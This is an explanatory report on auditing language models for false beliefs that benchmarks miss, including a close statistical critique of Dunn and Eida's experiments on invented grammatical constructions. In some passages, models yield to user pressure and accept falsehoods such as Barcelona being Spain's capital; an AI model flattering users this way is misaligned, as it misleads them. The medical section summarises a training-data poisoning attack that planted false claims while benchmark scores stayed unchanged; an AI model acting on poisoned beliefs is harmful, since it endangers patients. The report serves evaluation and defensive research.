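# Auditing a language model for incorrect beliefs that nobody thought to test

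## What is an incorrect belief in a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what should come next. Training on a very large body of text leaves the model with a store of information, such as birthdays, capital cities, rules of grammar and the names of software packages, and some of that information is wrong. An audit for incorrect beliefs is an attempt to find the errors, including those that nobody suspected and so nobody wrote a test for. The auditor first has to decide what counts as an incorrect belief, because a model can also give false answers for other reasons.

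### From text to probabilities

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example prompt "New Orleans is in". The model splits the prompt into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a long series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" comes to reflect the "New" before it. A small neural network then transforms each list separately. These internal numbers are called the model's activations. The model uses the last layer's list for the final token, "in", to compute a probability for every token that could follow. In a good model, "Louisiana" gets a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the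 process.

Developers first train a language model by giving it the start of a passage, comparing its prediction with the real next token, and adjusting its parameters (the numbers that govern its computation) to make that token slightly more probable. In a second phase, fine-tuning, people commonly rate whole answers, and developers adjust the model to favour the higher-rated ones. Nobody enters facts into a database in either phase, so there is no file of facts to proofread.

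### Two ways of asking

A behavioural query uses only the model's outputs. An auditor can ask for the capital of Spain, which is easy, or compare the probabilities that the model gives to "Madrid" and "Barcelona" after the words "The capital of Spain is". But the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann point out in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that everything in the prompt can sway the answer. A model asked about its own beliefs also probably produces a reply that fits its training, rather than looking up an inner record.

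The other way is to look at the activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier, separate from the model, that takes in one list of activations and puts out a number between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is a list of thousands of activations at one layer and one token, usually the last token of a statement, because only that token's activations can reflect the whole statement. The list w holds one weight for each activation, and w·h is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight. The constant b is added to that sum. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z to a number p between 0 and 1, which the auditor reads as the probability that the statement is true. If h had only two numbers, 2 and −1, with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and b = −0.5, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and p would be about 0.88.

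Researchers train the probe on statements labelled true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose method Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt, used 6,084 statements, roughly half true and half false, about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Researchers run each statement through the model, record h, and adjust w and b until p is near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. They usually do this by minimising the sum of −log p over the true statements and −log(1 − p) over the false ones. Training the probe does not change the language model. Researchers can then apply the probe to unlabelled statements, but the results depend heavily on how much those statements differ from the training set.

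A probe might track truth or what the model treats as true. The difference matters for an audit because the first kind of probe would give a model's false belief a low p, while the second would give it a high p. Researchers cannot tell from the labels alone which kind they have built, because the model is mostly right about well-known facts, so what it treats as true mostly matches what is true.

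### Four cases that look alike

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The same birthday can illustrate four different states of a model.

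The model may not know the date, perhaps because it never appeared in the training text or appeared too rarely for the model to learn it. If the model replies "I don't know", it is ignorant of the date but has no incorrect belief about it.

A model that lacks a fact may also guess, as DeepSeek-V3 seems to have done. The difference from the previous case is in what training rewards. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who tune their models to such tests therefore encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from its first phase of training should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.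 All three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave were false, but it gave a different one on each attempt.

A language model may store the right answer and still give a wrong one. For example, it might state Kalai's birthday correctly when asked directly, yet wrongly name him when asked for a computer scientist born in June. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected real cases of this. In one, a model answered "Hillary Clinton" when asked for a politician born in New York City, but contradicted that answer when asked separately about her birthplace. The study's three main models, all small, retracted at best about a quarter of such answers. Probes on the activations could not distinguish these wrong answers from right ones as the model answered, so Yang and Jia describe a momentary belief that conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. For an auditor, the stored fact is correct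 and the error is in how the model retrieves it. Much the same is true when a model agrees to a false birthday because a user insists on it.

A model has an incorrect belief only when it holds a wrong answer consistently. For example, it might give Kalai's date of birth as 15 June every time, however the question is worded, include him in lists of people born in June, and work out his age from that date.

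Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, turned part of that description into a strict test. They take the model's single most likely answer to a question, then sample 15 more with some randomness. If the first answer is wrong and all 16 mean the same thing, the error is self-consistent; if even one differs in meaning, it is inconsistent. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Those models date from 2024 and the trend may not hold for current ones, but it gives no reason to expect that scale alone will remove self-consistent errors. The test repeats each question in the same wording, so a misleading phrase could produce 16 identical wrong answers. Fine-tuning that taught the model to avoid a subject could do the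 same. A self-consistent error is therefore a candidate for a false belief, and the auditor still has to vary the wording of the question and how the model has to use the answer.

### Stated facts and unstated rules

A belief about someone's birthday is explicit, because one sentence can state it and one question can elicit it. Much of what a model learns is not stated in any single sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein mention studies that used probes and similar methods to recover, from activations alone, whether a word was a subject or a plural, and where the pieces were on the board in the game Othello. There is also evidence that models represent spatial relations. Such a rule or map is an implicit belief, meaning that it affects many outputs but no single output states all of it.

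Errors in a model's implicit beliefs can be hard to see. Suppose a model had learned that a verb agrees with the nearest noun before it. It would get most English sentences right, because the nearest noun is usually the subject, and would make mistakes only in sentences like "the key to the cabinets are missing". A model that placed Prague east of Vienna (it lies to the west) would give various wrong directions and distances, each of which might look like a separate mistake. Asking the first model for its agreement rule wouldn't help much, since it could state the textbook rule and still apply its own.

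Methods for listing a model's beliefs mostly list only explicit ones. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extracted 101 million facts from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The paper notes that even this figure covers only encyclopedic knowledge and leaves out what the model has learned about language and procedures.

### Does a language model have beliefs at all?

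Some researchers think it is a mistake to use the word "belief" for language models. Emily Bender and her co-authors described a language model as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan argued that a bare model only predicts sequences, so it has no notion of truth or falsehood; an encyclopedia also contains facts, but nobody thinks it believes them.

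Levinstein and Herrmann (2025), in *Still no lie detector for language models*, reply that the sceptics are wrong to infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. An investor may care only about profit, but she will still form beliefs about companies because accurate beliefs help her make money. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it largely an empirical question whether a particular model does this. They allow that it may not, since some tasks put little pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all. It seems right to look to evidence for the answer rather than to arguments from principle.

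Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on matters where the model ought to be right; it should be coherent, so that a high value for a sentence goes with a low value for its negation; it should work the same way across subjects; and the model should use it in producing its output. A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. The accuracy requirement is awkward when looking for false beliefs, because it calibrates the method on truths. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this. They want a reliable way to identify true beliefs first, and would then extend it to systematically false ones.

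A more recent test ignores the internals. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the view that a system has beliefs if assuming so predicts its actions well. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three fields (screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and put 16 different prompts to the models about every case, some asking for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They then supposed that one hidden number z between 0 and 1 lay behind all the answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision j the assumption is

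logit P(yes | z) = a_j + b_j · logit(z)

where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)), and a_j and b_j are constants for that prompt. If the model has something like a belief, z as estimated from some of its answers should predict the others. For the most capable models it did: the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% for chance. Weaker models did clearly worse. The cases were judgements under uncertainty rather than stored facts, so the result carries over to birthdays only by analogy. And nothing in the method requires z to be right. A model could be perfectly coherent and wrong throughout.

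Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found less stability. They count a model as endorsing a proposition if it presents the proposition as true, and they look at whether it also gives reasons and draws inferences from it. They tried to argue 16 models, eight from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026, out of five commonplace beliefs, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. In some conversations the models gave way. Some accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the researchers had established that user and model were friends and that friends trust each other. The newer models often held out longer. These conversations show that models can give way, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens, and a model that yields to emotional pressure may still answer "Madrid" in the next conversation. This is evidence against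 the idea that models hold such commitments as firmly as people do, but it does not show that they have no commitments.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) build that difference between an answer under pressure and an answer without it into their working definition of belief in *Telling FIBS*, a study of probes for detecting deception. They admit that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes a statement, and they accept any one of three grounds for saying so. The text in front of the model may contain clear evidence for the statement. The model may assert the statement with high probability once the auditor removes whatever pressure or incentive led it to say the opposite. Or the model may have done well on training text that it could not predict well without taking the statement as true. An audit of what a model has stored needs the second or third ground, because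 the first concerns what the model has just read.

This report uses the word "belief" rather than "knowledge" because in philosophy knowledge has to be true, and *Belief in the Machine* (2024) concludes that false knowledge is therefore a contradiction in terms. Computer scientists use the words more loosely, and Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, in *Defining Knowledge* (2024), show papers using them interchangeably. Hu and colleagues called their collection of facts GPTKB, with KB for "knowledge base", because the term is common in the field. They remark that "belief base" would have been equally appropriate, because the collection contains false and inconsistent statements.

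For an audit, an incorrect belief, or false belief, is a false claim or rule that a model stably treats as true across wordings and uses. Some false beliefs will be more stable than others. Establishing that a belief is false requires a ground truth, which is an outside record or judgement to check against. The definition takes no side on whether models are conscious or understand anything. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper that defends ascribing mental states to language models, compares this to how people credit a dog with beliefs without supposing that they are just like human ones. Latent knowledge is the wider term for everything a model has stored, whether or not it is correct and whether or not the model ever states it.

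### Where false beliefs come from

Models can learn mistakes that people repeat in writing. Tan and colleagues name widespread misconceptions in training data as a possible cause of self-consistent errors, though they did not test this. Text also goes out of date. The years mentioned in GPTKB drop off sharply after 2023, when GPT-4o-mini's training data end, so the model would still hold the old version of anything that changed later. A model can also extend a pattern too far and fill in a fact that no text stated, correctly or incorrectly. Finally, someone who controls the training data can poison them, and Herrmann and Levinstein compare that person to Descartes's deceiving demon.

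Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, traced false outputs back to large collections of training text and found that the causes differ by subject. When models wrote code that called on non-existent software packages, the invented names often appeared in the training text. When models gave the wrong universities for US senators, the training text often contained the correct information. The study did not separate stable errors from guesses, so it shows where false answers come from but not how many of them are beliefs. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under the standard training objective, a well-trained model will produce some errors even if every sentence it learned from was true.

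## Why does confirming what a model knows not reveal what it has wrong?

Most tests of a language model's knowledge are confirmatory. The test writer starts from a fact or rule they already accept and checks whether the model has learned it. Such a test can show that the model lacks it, but shows very little about what else the model has learned.

Linguists who study language models mostly test for constructions they already know. A construction is a grammatical pattern that pairs a form with a meaning. For example, English speakers usually say "five terrible weeks", but they can also say "a terrible five weeks", and linguists treat the unusual word order as a construction of its own. To find out whether a model has learned it, a linguist collects or writes examples and checks whether the model can tell them apart from similar sentences. *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*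 (Dunn and Eida, 2025) points out that the linguist can then conclude only that the model has learned the construction, if it passes, or that the model is wrong, if it fails. No result could show that the construction doesn't exist, or that the model has also learned constructions unknown to any human speaker.

### What a test built from truths measures

Let T be the set of truths in some field, and K the set of claims or rules the model treats as true in that field, rightly or wrongly. Their overlap, K ∩ T, is the set of truths the model holds. Vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set.

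recall = |K ∩ T| / |T|

precision = |K ∩ T| / |K|

Recall is the share of the truths that the model holds, and precision is the share of what it holds that is true.

A confirmatory test takes a sample from T and counts how many items the model gets right. If the model knows 450 out of 500 randomly chosen truths, the estimate of its recall is 90%, with a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. A bigger sample would narrow the margin. But every item in the sample comes from T, and false beliefs lie outside T by definition. If F is the number of false beliefs, then

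precision = |K ∩ T| / (|K ∩ T| + F)

If the tester knows the size of T, the test can estimate |K ∩ T|, the number of truths the model holds. It can't estimate F, the number of falsehoods the model believes, because a model that holds the same truths would get the same score whether F were zero or a million.

Dunn and Eida illustrate this with a hypothetical English speaker who knows 10,000 constructions and a model that knows 9,000 of them. The model's recall is 90%. If the model has also learned 20,000 constructions that don't exist, its recall is still 90%, but its precision is 9,000/29,000, or about 31%. More than two-thirds of the constructions it has learned are wrong. If it has learned only 1,000 non-existent constructions, its precision is 90%. A linguist who tested only real constructions would get the same score in both cases.

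These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The argument is only that a high recall score is no evidence that models hold few false beliefs, not that they hold many. Dunn and Eida suspect that the number of incorrect constructions could be vast. Their experiments looked for such constructions in two models, which provides evidence about whether F is above zero but doesn't measure F.

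Adding false items to the test may not reveal what else the model has wrong. Many tests already contain some, such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The test's writer picks these to go with a particular truth, usually because they look tempting beside it, so how often a model accepts them could be very different from how often it is wrong elsewhere.

Randomly sampling from all false statements would avoid that bias, but it would be too inefficient to be practical. A person has one true birthday and hundreds of possible false ones, and the number of grammatical rules that English doesn't have is unlimited. Suppose an auditor could list a billion false rules, and the model had learned 20,000 of them. The auditor would have to test 50,000 rules on average to find one that the model had learned.

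An auditor could estimate precision much more easily from a sample of K, the model's beliefs, by checking each one and counting those that are false. But a model doesn't come with a list of its beliefs, so the auditor has nothing to sample from until someone finds a way to extract them.

### Topics and contrasts that nobody thought of

Real tests don't cover all of T either. Hu and colleagues call this "availability bias", meaning that a test brings out a language model's beliefs only on topics the experimenter already knew about and chose to include. The term comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used it for people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A typical study takes questions from an existing benchmark (a standard set of test questions), or facts from a public database such as Wikidata, and measures the fraction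 the model gets right. The samples range from a few hundred items to about 100,000. Adding more items from the same source doesn't remove the bias.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write out its own beliefs instead of answering prepared questions, and found that it had substantial knowledge about art periods and hobbies, which existing knowledge bases don't cover. A test built from those knowledge bases would have missed both the model's correct and incorrect beliefs about hobbies.

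A benchmark's writers draw on a smaller set B within T, and the score estimates |K ∩ B|/|B|. That number is probably higher than recall over all of T, because databases tend to record facts about well-documented people and places, and those facts are likely to appear more often in a model's training data. So a benchmark can overstate a model's recall while leaving its precision unknown.

Tests of grammar often use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in just one feature. For example, "The key to the cabinets is missing" and "The key to the cabinets are missing" differ only in whether the verb is singular or plural. An auditor compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. A model that has learned how English verbs agree with their subjects should give the first a higher probability, and the auditor can attribute the difference in probability to the verb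 because the sentences are otherwise identical.

To write that pair, someone had to know to vary the verb and know which version was correct. Suppose a model had learned a rule that English doesn't have, such as that verbs of motion mean something slightly different when the sentence opens with a year. Comparing "In 1990 she walked home" with "Yesterday she walked home" might reveal this rule, but no linguist has a reason to compare them. Even if someone did, the result would be hard to interpret because both sentences are good English. There is no correct preference to score the model against, and a model will nearly always assign a higher probability to one of two acceptable sentences than to the other.

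Dunn and Eida conclude that nobody can write minimal pairs for an error until someone has discovered it another way. After that, the pairs are useful for checking how far the error extends.

They also argue that T itself is uncertain in grammar. Linguists often have no reproducible criterion for what counts as a construction and rely on their own intuitions as speakers. But a language model has learned from text by many communities. A pattern that an American linguist takes for an error might be an established construction in Nigerian or Indian English, so some patterns missing from a linguist's list could be correct.

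### When a wrong answer does expose a false belief

Ordinary benchmarks can still find some false beliefs. If a model answers "Sydney" every time anyone asks for the capital of Australia, checking its answers against a list of true capitals will reveal the error. A country normally has one capital, so the false belief takes the place of the true one and the model gets the question wrong. Recall also limits the number of errors on questions of this kind, because a model that is right about 90% of capitals can be wrong about at most 10%. The same is true of dates of birth and chemical symbols. The auditor would have to separate false beliefs from guesses, but would know which answers to check.

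This reply holds only when a false belief displaces a truth that the test covers. Many questions, such as which prizes Nelson Mandela won, have several right answers. A model could correctly believe that he won the Nobel Peace Prize and wrongly believe that he won three other prizes. It would still get full marks on a question about the Nobel. A model could also learn a construction that doesn't exist and still learn a real one, such as "a terrible five weeks". And a false belief about a hobby won't lower the model's score if the benchmark has no questions about hobbies.

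A benchmark's writers can also start from errors. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. They were looking for what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model learns to give because people often write them. They first wrote questions about misconceptions, tested them on the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and threw out the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model.

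Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so "No comment" is truthful. They therefore also score whether an answer is informative, and they loosely compare truthfulness to precision and informativeness to recall. TruthfulQA does measure something like precision, but only for answers to its own 817 questions.

The best model in 2021 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for one person with internet access, who answered 250 of them. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass and reflections, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had expected this because a bigger model reproduces its training text better, which should make it multiply more accurately but also repeat more superstitions.

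Those results are out of date. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was probably close to human level on a new version in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. The paper attributed part of the improvement to the training that developers do after the first phase, and noted that they may use TruthfulQA or similar questions as a target in that training. Developers have released much stronger models since, though reliable TruthfulQA scores for them are hard to find.

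A high score on the benchmark is also less informative than it looks. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Several of the wrong options could be paraphrases of one another, so a test-taker could do well by picking the odd one out. The new version was a response to this finding.

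The two-answer version has a different flaw, which is that the form of the answers hints at which one is true. *Judging by the cover* (2026) describes a classifier that never sees the question and looks only at six surface features of each answer, such as its length and whether it opens with a negation. It picks the true answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The strongest clue is an opening negation, which appears in 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones. This is probably because the test asks about popular myths, and the true answer to such a question is often "No".

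There is some evidence that models don't depend much on these clues. Nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list, although the longer list offered more chances to spot an odd one out. And after *Judging by the cover* removed enough question pairs to bring its classifier down to about 52%, the ranking of 14 open-weight models stayed much the same. Even so, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group of AI evaluation researchers, regards top scores on a benchmark with known flaws as the worst case, because they create false confidence that a question has been settled.

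For an audit, the bigger limitation is what the questions cover. Lin and colleagues could write a question about broken mirrors because they knew the superstition existed and was false. A perfect score would show that a model had avoided, or learned not to repeat, several hundred mistakes that people had already recognised. It would be weak evidence about errors that only a model makes, which don't appear in lists of popular myths because people don't believe them.

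### False medical claims that benchmarks missed

An experiment on medical language models shows how a benchmark can miss errors. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) simulated an attacker who inserts false medical claims into a model's training data. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. The misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, yet performance on standard benchmarks did not change. About 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources, so similar claims could presumably get in without an attacker.

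The 4.8% is an increase, so without the starting rate we can't tell how often the model gave harmful answers. An increase in harmful completions also doesn't prove that the model held the false claims as stable beliefs. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) came closer to showing stable beliefs in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. They planted false biomedical facts in several models and found that these persisted when the prompts were reworded, while the models predicted ordinary text as well as before.

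Alber and colleagues' result supports the argument about coverage more than the argument about non-existent constructions. Medical misinformation contradicts what doctors know, so a test with the right questions could have caught it, but the benchmarks evidently didn't have enough of them. The researchers could write prompts that brought out the harm because they knew what they had planted, but an auditor who wasn't told about the misinformation would have seen only normal scores. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a medical review, concludes that benchmark performance alone can't serve as a primary safety signal.

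Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks what a model writes against an independent reference, using biomedical knowledge graphs instead of exam questions. These graphs are databases that record how drugs, diseases and other medical concepts are related. According to Artsi and colleagues, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful output, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score is an average that is high only if a screen catches most of the harmful output and raises few false alarms. Together, the two figures imply that about four-fifths of what the screen flagged was harmful.

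Unlike a benchmark, the screen starts with the model's own output, a sample from K mixed with guesses, and compares it with a ground truth. It can flag a false claim that nobody had thought to ask about. But it can only check claims against what the graph contains, and a true statement that is missing from the graph may look like an error. It also can't detect a false belief until the model writes it down. If a model held a false belief about a rare drug interaction and no user raised the subject, the screen would miss it.

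## What happened when linguists looked for grammar a model had learned in error?

Dunn and Eida argued that the usual tests can't reveal false constructions, and they also tried to find some. They ran one experiment on GPT-4's answers and another on the activations of a much smaller model, and published both in the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop on construction grammar and language processing. They concluded that both models had learned constructions that English doesn't have, and that standard tests would have confirmed them as real. The experiments support the claim about tests fairly well, but their support for the claim about what the models had learned is much weaker.

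### The sentences

Dunn and Eida took 500 sentences from the Universal Dependencies corpora, which are collections of text annotated with the grammatical role of each word. They chose 100 for each of five clause types:

- intransitive, with no object ("One little boy stands up")
- transitive, with a noun phrase as object ("They just built a hotel in Syria")
- transitive, with a clause as object ("Quinn realized that he should be going")
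- passive ("boarding will be denied by the airline")
- double object ("Silent, I give his case some thought")

The linguists searched the annotations for candidate sentences, then read the sentences to check that each set of 100 contained, in their judgement, only one clause-level construction. The sentences in a set still differed in vocabulary, topic and smaller details of structure. If a model consistently divided one of these sets into two constructions, it would be making a distinction that linguists don't make.

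### Sorting sentences under an invented name

The first experiment adapted an existing test of GPT-4. In the original, the prompt names a real construction, such as "let alone", and gives an example. It then lists six more sentences, and GPT-4 has to pick the three that contain the construction.

Dunn and Eida replaced the construction's real name with an invented one, such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction" or "the Reverted Focus construction". They drew the example and the six sentences at random from a single clause type, so none of the six was a better answer than the others. They ran 100 prompts for each combination of five invented names and five clause types, or 2,500 in all.

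The linguists reasoned that if GPT-4 was improvising, its choices should change with the name or the example. If it had learned a false construction, it should keep grouping the same sentences together. They counted two sentences as grouped when GPT-4 picked both or left out both. GPT-4 grouped one pair of transitive sentences in all four prompts that included both, for an agreement of 100%. It grouped another pair in two of three prompts, for an agreement of 66%.

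Agreement for the 25 combinations of name and clause type ranged from 90.3% to 94.5%. A linguist who believed in the Pristine Exemplar construction and read agreement as accuracy would have taken these figures as confirmation. Dunn and Eida call this a confirmation bias in the method and write that they "could have confirmed any constructional analysis in this way".

They also looked for larger groups. They recorded how often each pair of sentences had appeared together in GPT-4's answers, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide each clause type into two groups based on those frequencies. Between 71.1% and 80.5% of sentences, depending on the clause type, had appeared only with members of their own group. Dunn and Eida read the groups and found no grammatical difference between them. For example, one group of passives included "Sufaat was arrested in December 2001 upon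 his return to Malaysia", and the other included a sentence about an aide in Najaf who "was suddenly arrested along with 13 other members of his organization".

A few times, GPT-4 replied that none of the six sentences matched. According to one reply, they all lacked, among other things, a possessive pronoun as the subject of a subordinate clause after a verb of cognition. Dunn and Eida found this partly nonsensical and far too specific to describe a construction. They suggest that people learn constructions because they forget the details of particular sentences, whereas a large model can retain rare patterns over long stretches of text and may build false constructions from them. This conjecture is reasonable, but a model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence of how it produced that answer.

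### What would random sorting score?

Dunn and Eida report agreement of 90 to 95%, but they don't report what GPT-4 would have scored by picking sentences at random. That score can be estimated from the design of the experiment.

A set of 100 sentences contains 4,950 pairs, and a prompt with six sentences contains 15. The chance that two given sentences appear together in a given prompt is therefore 15/4,950, or 1 in 330. Over 100 prompts, about 74% of pairs never appear together. Of the roughly 1,300 that do, about 1,110 appear together once, 167 twice and 18 more often.

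A pair that meets only once can't be inconsistent. Whatever GPT-4 does with it, the agreement is 100%.

Now suppose that GPT-4 picks three sentences at random every time. Of the 15 pairs in a prompt, three are among the sentences it picks and three are among those it leaves out, so two sentences end up together with probability 6/15 = 0.4 and apart with probability 0.6. A pair that appears in two prompts gets the same result both times with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Its agreement is 100% if the results match and 50% if they differ, so the average is 76%. Pairs that appear in three prompts also average 76%.

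The overall score for random sorting depends on how the researchers treat pairs that met once:

| Treatment of pairs | Expected agreement from random sorting |
|---|---|
| Include pairs that met once, and give every pair equal weight | about 97% |
| Include pairs that met once, and weight pairs by number of meetings | about 94% |
| Leave out pairs that met once | about 76% |

These figures assume that each prompt's six sentences are drawn independently from the full 100. They also assume that when two sentences appear together in several prompts, their agreement is the share of those prompts that gave the more common result, as in the two examples above.

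The 25 reported agreement figures average 93%. GPT-4 was no more consistent than random sorting if the figures include pairs that met only once, but much more consistent if they exclude them. The paper doesn't specify which, and its worked examples don't settle the question because their pairs met three or four times. Until the question is settled, the figures can't show that GPT-4 had learned a false construction.

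Each score measures consistency under only one name, so the similar scores under all five names don't support Dunn and Eida's conclusion that the name had no influence. GPT-4 could have sorted the sentences one way under "Pristine Exemplar" and another way under "Reverted Focus" and still scored 93% on both. Random sorting would also give similar scores under every name.

The larger groups are harder to explain by chance. If Dunn and Eida pooled the prompts for all five names, each sentence should have appeared in about 15 of GPT-4's answers, with two other sentences each time. If the sentences had been sorted at random into groups of similar size, hardly any would have appeared only with sentences from their own group. The 71 to 80% would therefore be good evidence of some stable pattern if it is a share of sentences. If it is instead the share of pairs that fall within one group, it could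 easily be due to chance, because two groups of 85 and 15 sentences would give 74% without any pattern. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the groups.

Even a stable pattern in GPT-4's choices might not reflect a construction it had learned. The prompt told it to pick three of the six sentences, so it had to divide them somehow. It might tend to pick short sentences, or ones that look like textbook examples, whatever the construction was called. People given the same instruction might do the same without believing that the Pristine Exemplar construction exists, but no human group did the task for comparison.

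### Splitting a model's embeddings

In the second experiment, Dunn and Eida ran the same 500 sentences through Pythia 1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, without asking it any questions. For each sentence, they averaged the activations from the model's last two layers into one list of numbers, called an embedding.

An embedding reflects a sentence's topic and vocabulary as well as its grammar. To reduce this, they also shuffled the words of each sentence, computed an embedding for the shuffled version and subtracted it from the original:

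grammar-focused embedding = embedding(sentence) − embedding(shuffled sentence)

The two versions contain the same words, so what remains should mostly reflect word order.

The linguists first checked that real constructions could be distinguished by their embeddings. They trained a linear classifier, like the probe described earlier, to tell each clause type from each of the others. They used five-fold cross-validation, training on four-fifths of the sentences, testing on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every sentence had been tested once.

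Dunn and Eida then invented a distinction within each clause type by using k-means to divide its 100 embeddings into two groups, and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. They call this a puppet hypothesis because it stands in for a mistaken linguist's theory that the two groups are different constructions. The scores below are F-scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Clause type | Real distinction, direct | Real distinction, grammar-focused | Invented split, direct | Invented split, grammar-focused |
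|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intransitive | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Transitive, noun phrase | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Transitive, clause | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Passive | 0.91 | 0.85 | no split | 0.99 |
| Double object | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The classifier did better on the invented distinction than on the real one for every clause type that the clustering split. Dunn and Eida report that the clustering formed a single group for the passives with direct embeddings. K-means normally returns as many groups as the researcher requests, so perhaps one group was too small to use.

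The split put the transitive sentences "In March 1613 he bought a gatehouse in the former Blackfriars priory" and "He bought a postcard of brilliant blue sea and dazzling white ruins" in different groups. Both have a subject, the verb "bought" in the same sense, and a noun phrase as object. Linguists would call these the same construction, but a test based on the split would have supported treating them as two.

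Another of the printed pairs is "I realize that some were not signed by the artist" and "Nor did she realize that he wrote popular literature". The second sentence puts "did" before its subject, as English requires after "nor", which is a recognised grammatical pattern. This difference can't explain the whole split, because the other sentences printed from that group have the usual word order. But it shows that sentences in a set could differ in grammatical details that Dunn and Eida hadn't matched.

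### Why the invented split was easy to recover

The high scores look less surprising given how k-means works. The algorithm starts with two points, called centres, and assigns each embedding to the nearer one. It then moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

Call the final centres c₁ and c₂. An embedding h belongs to the second group if it is closer to c₂ than to c₁. Squaring the two distances and cancelling the terms they share turns this condition into

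(c₂ − c₁)·h + (|c₁|² − |c₂|²)/2 > 0

where |c| is the length of c. This is the formula for a linear probe, w·h + b > 0, with w = c₂ − c₁ and a constant b. So k-means draws exactly the kind of boundary that a linear classifier can learn, whatever the embeddings contain.

As a simpler example, suppose a researcher measures the heights of 100 adults, uses k-means to divide them into a tall group and a short group, and trains a classifier to predict the group from height. The classifier will be right almost every time, even on people it wasn't trained on. This doesn't show that there are two kinds of people, because height varies continuously and the classifier has only learned the cutoff that k-means created.

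Cross-validation doesn't remove the problem, because k-means used all 100 embeddings to draw the line before the researchers set any aside for testing. But if the embeddings varied equally in thousands of unrelated directions, a line learned from 80 sentences would probably do badly on the other 20. The high scores therefore suggest that each set varies strongly along one or a few directions. They don't show what varies, which might be sentence length, topic, formality or something about grammar.

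Dunn and Eida considered such explanations. They report that length alone couldn't account for the groups, and the invented splits scored just as well on the grammar-focused embeddings. But the subtraction doesn't isolate grammar perfectly. It apparently removed some grammatical information, since scores on the real distinctions fell in all five cases, and it may have left in some non-grammatical information. Shuffling also produces very strange text, and the strangeness could affect long and short sentences differently.

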